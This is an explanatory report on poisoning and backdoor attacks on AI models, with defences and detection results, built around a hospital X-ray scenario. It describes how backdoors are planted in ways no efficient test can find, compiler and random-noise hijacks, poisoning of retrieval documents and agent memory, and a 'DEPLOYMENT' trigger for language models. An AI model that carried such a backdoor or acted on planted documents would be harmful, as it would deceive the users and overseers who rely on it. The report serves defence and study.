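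A partial result can still help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The group of prompts that its method ranked most suspicious included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have helped a person narrow the search for the trigger.

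### Results from the TrojAI programme

The broadest tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme IARPA ran from 2020. Research teams submitted detectors to NIST, which ran them on clean and backdoored models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

Weight analysis calculates statistics about a model's weights and passes them to a classifier trained on other models, some clean and some backdoored. It is fast but needs a collection of comparable models, and it was less accurate on larger models. Trigger inversion, the method Neural Cleanse uses, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. It takes much more computation but did better on larger models.

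The programme scored detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results teams achieved with each approach.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
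| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models applies only to backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, because NIST included no others. When researchers ran the four top detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker may not need such a reliable backdoor, since one that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

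The same weakness did not appear in question-answering models, where less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. But the teams had to adapt their detectors to each kind of model, and many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters.

Clean models caused false alarms too. If the cows in a model's training pictures are mostly on grass, the model may learn to label any picture of grass "cow". Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker could exploit it, and a detector may be unable to distinguish it from a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. An alarm can therefore be a useful warning even when no attacker was involved.

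### What an alarm is worth

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. In a hypothetical example, an organisation scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

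If 1% of models have a backdoor, only about 15% of the models that the detector flags have one. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. If the organisation runs a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged models, about 77% of the models that both detectors flag would have a backdoor. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a natural Trojan might fool both.

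Small tests show little about how often a scanner raises false alarms. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. With a 20% false alarm rate, only about 4% of the alarms in the invented example would be real.

The proportion would be lower still if backdoors were rarer than one in 100. Nobody knows how common poisoned weights are. If they were as rare as the malicious templates in Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, the hypothetical detector would raise roughly 2,500 false alarms for every backdoor it correctly flagged.

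### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors would reduce these errors, but no efficient detector can catch every backdoor if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this and gives two main constructions, which differ in what the tester can see.

The first method uses digital signatures. The attacker controls the finished model and adds a check that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a signature. These parts could be tiny variations in the brightness of certain pixels. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives its normal answer.

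The attacker has the private key, so they can give any X-ray a valid signature by changing it invisibly. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that nobody can forge one efficiently, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. But someone who inspects the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

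The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that adds up cosine waves:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\cos(w_i^\top x + b_i)$$

The sign of $f(x)$ gives the answer, for example positive for pneumonia and negative for no pneumonia. Training draws each $w_i$ and $b_i$ at random and then learns only the values $a_i$. The attacker interferes with nothing except the random draw. They choose a secret direction $s$ and pick each $w_i$ so that $w_i^\top s$ is very close to an odd multiple of $\pi$. Moving a cosine's input by an odd multiple of $\pi$ reverses its sign, so

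$$f(x+s) \approx -f(x)$$

Adding $s$ to an input therefore reverses almost any answer. To someone who doesn't know $s$, the values of $w_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing them from random numbers means solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe no efficient method exists, because one would also lead to an efficient quantum method for problems that several modern encryption schemes depend on.

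The proof does not apply to ordinary backdoors, and scanners do find some of those. The second construction covers simple models that rely on random features, and nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way. The attacker must also control the random numbers used in training, so the attack would be much harder if the developer committed to a seed that others could check. But a buyer usually receives only the finished weights, and in that case the result rules out a scanner that can certify any given model as clean.

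### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists.

Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input. A model gets nearly every input right, but answers 100 when the input is 7, the attacker's trigger. To find the answer for 7 without entering it, the user picks a random number, such as 12, and asks about 19 (7 + 12) and 12. The model answers 57 and 36, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result, in case one of the inputs happens to be the trigger.

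This works whatever the attacker did to the model, because it relies on a property of the task. A linear rule $g$ always satisfies $g(x) = g(x+r) - g(r)$. The proofs also cover polynomial rules and some others, but nobody knows of a similar property for diagnosing pneumonia. If the hospital added a random image to an X-ray, the combined image would have no correct diagnosis from which to recover the diagnosis for the original X-ray.

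Methods for realistic models come without such a proof. TrojAI scored them by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack's success that a repair eliminates by the share of the model's accuracy that it preserves:

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 96% to 24% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The best entry for language models on the programme's leaderboard scored 0.52.

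One team scored at least 0.94 on street-sign classifiers using a second network that corrects a classifier's internal activity as it processes an image. The team trained this network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, which is a collection a hospital would not have.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method than ordinary safety training, improved backdoor removal in the language models tested, without using the trigger. Researchers can measure this improvement because they planted the backdoor and know how to activate it, but a hospital that applied the same method could not check whether it had worked.

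### Limiting the damage if every check fails

An organisation can limit what a backdoored model is able to do. A hospital program that drafts discharge letters needs only one patient's record at a time, so the hospital can withhold permission to run commands, send email or read stored passwords. A backdoor then cannot use those permissions. If an agent needs a risky permission, a person can approve each use.

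The hospital can isolate the model by running it on a separate machine that blocks all outgoing connections except those the model needs. This would protect the systems around the model and make it much harder for a backdoor to send out patient data, but it would not prevent a wrong diagnosis.

To catch wrong answers, the hospital needs a second opinion from a radiologist or from a model with a different origin. Suppose a trigger makes the first model miss every tumour, and an unrelated second model normally finds 90% of them. If a person reviewed every scan on which the two models disagreed, the hospital would still catch about 90% of the tumours the attacker wanted to hide.

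Monitoring can also reveal a backdoor while it is active. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect an active backdoor from a language model's internal activity. Their average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came right after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. These probes had learned from examples with the trigger, which a buyer would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites other probes that scored above 0.99 in controlled tests, including some trained on generic examples without the trigger.

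If the hospital suspects a model, it has to be able to stop using it. That requires a replacement that staff have already tested on the hospital's own X-rays and connected to its systems. The replacement should not come from the same base model, since it might contain the same backdoor. A bill of materials can help show whether the two models share a base. If no suitable model exists, radiologists can read every scan themselves, provided the hospital has enough of them to sustain this.

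## Comparing the three classes and the cases that fit none neatly

If the hospital suspects that someone has tampered with its X-ray model, it has to decide whether to replace the data, the training software or the model itself. The table compares the three classes of attack on the points that affect this decision.

| | Dataset poisoning | Algorithm poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
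| Least access needed | Posting material where someone will collect it | Getting code into a package that the victim installs, or joining a federated project | Uploading a model under a plausible name |
| Control over the result | Indirect, because the victim decides how to train | Slight for one honest-looking participant, almost complete for someone who alters the optimiser | Complete until the victim adapts the model |
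| Who is affected | Everyone who trains on the data, and their users | Everyone who trains with the software or uses the shared model | Everyone who uses the file or builds on it |
| Whether clean data and retraining remove the harm | Yes, if training restarts from clean weights | Only if someone also repairs the procedure | Not reliably, if training restarts from the same file |
| Evidence that remains | The poisoned examples, if the developer kept them | Altered code or training logs, and sometimes nothing | The file, which an investigator can compare with a clean original if one exists |

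### Cheap access gives little control

An attacker can sometimes poison a dataset with only the access that any user has. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which attackers targeted VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. The attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

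Gao and colleagues concluded that poisoning code requires the least access to the victim's data and model. The attacker still has to get the code into a package that the victim installs, which is usually harder than posting a comment to poison training data.

Someone who posts comments cannot control how the developer filters the data or trains the model, whereas a malicious supplier controls both. An attacker who alters the loss code has intermediate control, because the code affects every batch but the attacker may never see the finished model.

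### What retraining would remove

Retraining helps only if it replaces the corrupted part. If an insider poisoned the hospital's own X-rays, the hospital can delete those images and fine-tune a fresh copy of the downloaded model. Continuing from its current weights would be less reliable, since backdoors often survive clean training. If the loss code is malicious, retraining on clean data plants the backdoor again. If the downloaded model contained the backdoor, all fine-tuning starts with it, so the hospital needs a different base model.

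Removing only some of the poisoned documents from a dataset can be enough to stop an attack. In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have left 100 and stopped that attack. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 625 documents, of which 250 would get through.

### What an investigator would find

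A developer who keeps an exact copy of the training data can search it later. A list of web addresses is a poor substitute, because the sites may have changed since the download. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack noticed in a deployed model back to the malicious training examples. The hospital could use this on its own X-rays, but not on the developer's data, which it doesn't have.

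Algorithm poisoning can leave less evidence. The triggered images that malicious loss code creates exist only in memory, and the attacker may later publish a clean version of the package. The trained weights remain, but they don't show how the backdoor got there. A developer who trained on poisoned data, a contractor who altered the loss and an intruder who edited the model file could each give the hospital a model that misses the same tumours.

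### Five uses of "model poisoning"

The class names also cause confusion, especially "model poisoning". In Comiter's Belfer Center report, the term means altering or replacing a trained model's file. This fits poorly with his general claim that poisoning happens "while the model is being learned", because an intruder can swap the file years after training ends.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines model poisoning in several ways. In one passage, the attacker controls the model and its parameters, and in another the attacker directly modifies a trained model. In the glossary, the attacker modifies the training process itself. These definitions cover different attacks, since altered loss code corrupts the training process without touching a trained model, while swapping a trained model's file leaves the training process intact. The taxonomy also lists the dropout attack as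 model poisoning because it comes through the supply chain, whereas this report counts it as algorithm poisoning.

The EU AI Act defines model poisoning more narrowly. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures against attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". This clearly covers a base model that the hospital's supplier fine-tunes. Read literally, it does not cover a finished model that an intruder swaps on the hospital's server, because nobody trains with it afterwards. The Act separately covers attacks on the training dataset as data poisoning, but altered loss code is neither part of that dataset nor a pre-trained component.

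These gaps may matter little in law, because the same paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, and its list of specific attacks also includes "model flaws". But the draft European standard *prEN 18282*, which is meant to help developers secure high-risk systems, repeats the Act's two definitions in its scope. A developer who used them as a checklist could secure the dataset and the base model but overlook the training code.

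OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, has a single entry for "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry covers data for pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding. MITRE ATLAS instead treats poisoning training data and manipulating a model as separate techniques.

A supplier that agrees in a contract to "prevent model poisoning" could be promising to protect stored files, check the base models it builds on, or secure its whole training process. The customer would do better to specify in the contract what the supplier must protect.

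### When the EU duty begins

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, and its duties have not started yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to set two starting dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. The earlier date for these uses was 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which can include diagnostic software sold as a medical device.

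The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A diagnostic model sold to a private clinic in July 2028 could therefore stay in use for years without being subject to the duty to guard against poisoning.

### One attack can belong to different classes

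The class of an attack also depends on whose perspective one takes. Suppose an attacker posts poisoned comments on thousands of websites, and a developer trains a base model on a public dataset that includes them. A hospital then downloads that model and lets a clinic use it through an online service.

| Victim | What it receives | How it would classify the attack | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
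| Dataset compiler | Web pages with the comments | Dataset poisoning | Remove the pages and publish a corrected version |
| Base-model developer | The dataset | Dataset poisoning | Remove the documents and train again |
| Hospital | The trained model | A poisoned model | Replace the model, or try to repair it without the data |
| Clinic | Only the model's answers | An unreliable service | Compare the answers with another source |

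Strictly speaking, this example is not model poisoning, because nobody altered or replaced the trained model. The developer trained it in good faith and published the resulting weights unchanged. But the hospital is in almost the same position as if an intruder had tampered with the file, because it has a compromised model and cannot inspect the training data.

The cases differ mainly in which checks could have helped. A digital signature would reveal the intruder's change but not the effect of the poisoned comments. The hospital therefore has to know what it received and where in the chain the corruption happened.

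A similar problem arises in federated learning when a technician at one hospital mislabels X-rays. The hospital's training software works correctly, so the attack is dataset poisoning from that hospital's point of view. The server receives only a harmful update. A public health agency that later downloads the shared model receives a poisoned one.

The hospital can stop the technician's attack by checking labels, which would not protect it against someone who controls the training software. Calling the attack algorithm poisoning just because it reaches the server as an update would hide this difference.

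### Clean files that produce a corrupted model

Attacks that present clean data in an order chosen to do harm are easier to classify. Every image and label is correct, so an audit of the dataset finds nothing wrong. The order is part of the training procedure, so these attacks are algorithm poisoning, even if the malicious code runs on the disk that stores the data.

A backdoor can also be in a model's structure. Vassilev and colleagues describe architectural backdoors, in which an attacker with access to the model's design or training environment changes how the network's parts connect. Although this changes the model, comparing its weights with those of a clean model would not necessarily reveal the backdoor. If the added connections themselves recognise the trigger, a developer who discards the weights and retrains the same structure on clean data could end up with the backdoor again.

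Chat templates are harder to classify. Changing the template in a GGUF file alters the model's file, so Comiter's definition of model poisoning covers it. But the template is text that the surrounding software processes, and changing it leaves the weights intact, so this is not a training-time attack as defined here. The victim can remove a malicious template by restoring a few lines of text, which would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

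### A backdoor added by the compiler

Before deployment, many developers run a model through a compiler, a program that translates the network's operations into fast instructions for a particular processor. The compiler has to rearrange and combine operations, so the compiled program never matches the original line by line.

ImpNet, a 2022 attack by Clifford and colleagues, inserts a backdoor during compilation. A malicious compiler adds instructions that check the input for the trigger and override the model's output when it is present. The dataset, training code and weights can all be clean, and tests of the model before compilation will not detect the backdoor.

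This attack fits none of the three classes. It resembles model poisoning because the hospital runs an altered version of a trained model, but retraining would not help if the hospital used the same compiler again. Compiling the original model with a trustworthy compiler would remove the backdoor without retraining. The hospital would have to test the compiled program to find the backdoor.

### Corrupted random numbers at generation time

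An attacker can also interfere while a model is running. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it in each of many steps, guided by the user's text prompt. With some common settings, the starting noise is the only random part, so the final image is

$$x_0 = f_\theta(z, c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $z$ for the noise and $c$ for the prompt. The same weights, noise and prompt always give the same image.

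*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a malicious software package that replaces the function for drawing random noise. The new function always returns noise the attacker chose in advance. An attacker who can guess a prompt the victim will use can search for noise that turns that prompt into a particular image. In 100 trials on three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the victim's output matched the attacker's image exactly. For settings that add more noise while generating the image, the attack fixes the random generator's seed, which makes those draws predictable too.

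According to the abstract, the attack works independently of the user's prompt, but its effect on other prompts was much weaker. The outputs scored 0.22 to 0.28 for similarity to the attacker's image, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was random. This suggests that the attacker has some influence over the picture, but far from full control.

Checking the weights would miss this attack because the model's file is identical to the official release. You et al. also call the attack inherently undetectable for this reason, but a user could notice it by entering the same prompt twice. They would normally expect two different images, and fixed noise would produce the same one both times. Comparing the installed packages with trusted copies could also reveal the replaced function. An attacker might avoid the repeated images by returning the chosen noise only occasionally,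 but this would make the attack less reliable.

The paper's defence is a hardware device that derives random numbers from quantum physics and passes the noise directly to the image generator. In one version of Stable Diffusion, this reduced the average similarity from 1.00 to 0.18. The defence works by bypassing the compromised function, and an ordinary random number generator from a trusted source should do the same. The test does not show that a quantum device is necessary. Neither would help if the malicious package also replaced the code that receives the noise.

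The attack leaves what the model learned unchanged, so it isn't a training-time attack. The same kind of compromised package would count as algorithm poisoning if it corrupted random numbers during training. If the hospital used the hijacked generator to create artificial X-rays for training another model, the attack would also be dataset poisoning, because the attacker would influence the new model's training examples.

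### Poisoned documents and memories

Many language-model products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads. The hospital could use this to give its discharge-letter program the latest dosage guidelines without retraining the model.

An attacker can change the answers by adding a single document to the collection, if it ranks high enough to be picked. Suppose the collection contains 10,000 documents and the software gives the model the three that best match each question. One false document, written to match questions about a particular drug, makes up 0.01% of the collection but a third of the documents the model receives for those questions.

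Researchers often call this poisoning, and the 2024 paper *PoisonedRAG* uses the phrase "knowledge poisoning". OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning also covers data for embedding, which turns documents into numbers so that software can search them. Vassilev and colleagues instead call the attacker's ability "resource control", meaning control over material the model reads while running. When that material contains hidden instructions, they classify the attack as indirect prompt injection.

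The second approach is more useful for choosing a repair. The weights have not changed, so deleting the false document can correct the next answer. Retraining the model would not help if the document stayed in the collection.

An agent's memory is harder to classify. Some agents save notes from one session and read them in later ones, so a false note can affect their behaviour for months, much as a backdoor would. The note is still text that someone can find and delete, but the agent may already have copied it into summaries or other notes, so deleting the document it came from might not be enough. The hospital would need a record of what each note was based on, or a copy of the memory from before the attack.

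The distinction no longer holds if the hospital later fine-tunes the model on old conversations. Any answers that repeated the document's false information would become training examples, and the model could learn the error. Deleting the document after that would no longer undo the harm.

### Sorting by asset, access or aim

Comiter's three classes sort attacks by the asset the attacker corrupts, which helps a defender know what to inspect and replace. They are less useful for deciding whom to guard against, because very different people can corrupt the same asset. An anonymous commenter and a hospital technician can both poison a dataset, but a web filter stops only the commenter. The classes also leave out the compiler, the template, the random numbers used at generation time and the document collection. A defender who uses the classes as a checklist should add the software and text that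 surround the finished model.

Sorting attacks by access starts with what the attacker can do. For models that make predictions, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, including control of the training data, of the model and of the source code. They separately record how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker is in between. An organisation that builds on a public model should expect attackers to know its starting weights, so a defence that works only against black-box attackers offers little reassurance.

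Sorting attacks by the access they require also helps identify where a defender can interrupt them. Most backdoor attacks need access to both the training and later inputs, so blocking either would be enough. Exceptions include Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review backdoor, which innocent users can trigger. But sorting by access can hide how long the harm lasts. Two attacks that both require changing source code differ in this way: the loss code plants a permanent backdoor, while the package that hijacks an image generator stops having an effect when the user removes the package.

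Sorting attacks by aim helps a defender choose tests. An accuracy test, for example, mainly helps detect general degradation. The NIST taxonomy separates attacks that make a system unavailable or useless, attacks that make it produce the outputs an attacker wants, and attacks that reveal private information. For generative models, it adds attempts to get around restrictions on misuse.

One method can serve several aims, though. The taxonomy's index lists model poisoning under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks, so a defender who looks up only one aim will find only part of the advice. Some attacks also don't fit neatly under one aim. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker makes a model fail on a whole group, such as patients over 80, while it works normally for everyone else.

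The attacker's aim may also be impossible to establish from the evidence. Vassilev and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data. The hospital may therefore be unable to tell whether there was an attack.

For an organisation that reuses models, access is probably the best starting point. Before anything goes wrong, the hospital can list who supplies its models, who can edit its X-rays and which packages its software installs. It may need a long investigation to learn which asset an attacker corrupted, and it may never learn why.
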